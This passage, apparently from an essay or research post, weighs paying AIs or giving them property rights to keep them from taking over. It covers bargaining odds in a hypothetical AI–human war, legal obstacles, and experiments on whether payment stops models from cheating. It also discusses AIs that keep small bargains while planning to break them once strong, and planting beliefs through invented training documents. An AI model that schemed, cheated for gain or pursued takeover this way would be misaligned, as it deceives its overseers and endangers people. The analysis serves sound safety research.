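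Even if these measures prevented a war, people's share of resources might keep shrinking. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Fighting is then worth 40% to each side, so both would prefer any division that gives each of them more than 40%. If the AI's chance of winning rose to 90%, fighting would be worth 72% to the AI and 8% to people. Peace would still be possible, but the AI could demand more than 72%.

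Korinek's model gives another reason for caution, because one condition that could protect people in it is that machines have no property rights. Salib and Goldstein want to give AIs those rights. Even if the rights prevented a violent conflict, they could still allow AIs to outbid people for land and energy. A limited wage would carry less of this risk than a general right to own property. A million agents paid 10 cents a day would together earn less than $40 million a year. The AI in the example from *Risk-Averse AIs* would also not become more willing to gamble as it grew richer.

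### Whether the law would allow it

Salib and Goldstein point out that corporations aren't conscious but can already own property, make contracts and sue. Foreign companies and immigrants also have these rights in the United States, even though they lack some or all political rights. The comparison with corporations makes giving AIs such rights less strange, but people own a corporation's shares and choose its directors, whereas no person would own the earnings of an AI that worked for itself.

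In 2022 Idaho passed a law against recognising AI as a legal person, and Utah did the same in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also stop AI systems from owning property. Nardo thinks legal personhood for AI is probably infeasible within five to ten years. Foundations and contracts between people could work without it, as long as the law allowed trustees to spend money for an AI's benefit.

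Private deals would still need political support. One critic of Nardo's proposal argued that if people have to bribe an AI to be safe, "something has gone seriously wrong", and doubted that any major government would accept it. The critic also feared that researchers who felt bound by promises to an AI would be easier to manipulate or blackmail. Paying only for help that people could verify, and only after the danger had passed, would reduce these risks but also make the offer less attractive to the AI.

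Opponents might also worry that people could never take back rights they had granted. Salib and Goldstein reply that if some AIs did something frightening, people would probably unite to withdraw the rights. This undermines their case, because an AI has less reason to rely on rights that people can easily withdraw. An AI would have more reason to trust a law that suspended its rights only if it broke a stated rule than one that gave people a general power to cancel them.

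### Experiments with real payments

Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether pay affects models at all. They could repeat the Claude experiment with several newer models, offering some only a chance to object, others a small payment as well, and others a payment 100 times larger. If the larger sums never changed what the models did, paying those models would be a poor safeguard.

Researchers could then test whether a wage's effect depends on how the chance of being paid compares with the chance of cheating successfully. Suppose a model can cheat on a task with a 50% chance of success, or do it honestly for a payment that has a 40% chance of arriving in some trials and a 60% chance in others. If the model is as risk-averse as the main example in *Risk-Averse AIs*, a large enough payment should persuade it to be honest at 60% but not at 40%. The result should also be the same across languages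 and whether the sum is given in dollars or cents.

Training models on invented documents, as Højmark and colleagues did, would be a convenient way to make them believe in large payments, but later models might learn that the payments were false and be less likely to believe real offers. Researchers would do better to offer modest sums and actually pay them, which would also build the record of kept promises that any larger deal would need.

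Settling the dispute over trade requires evidence from the economy. Salib and Goldstein's argument would look stronger if companies run mostly by AI agents kept hiring people because chips were scarce, and much weaker if those companies hired almost nobody and mainly competed with households for electricity.

None of these trials could show directly what an AI would do with a real chance to take over. An AI that planned to break its bargain once it was strong enough would also have reason to keep every small bargain until then.
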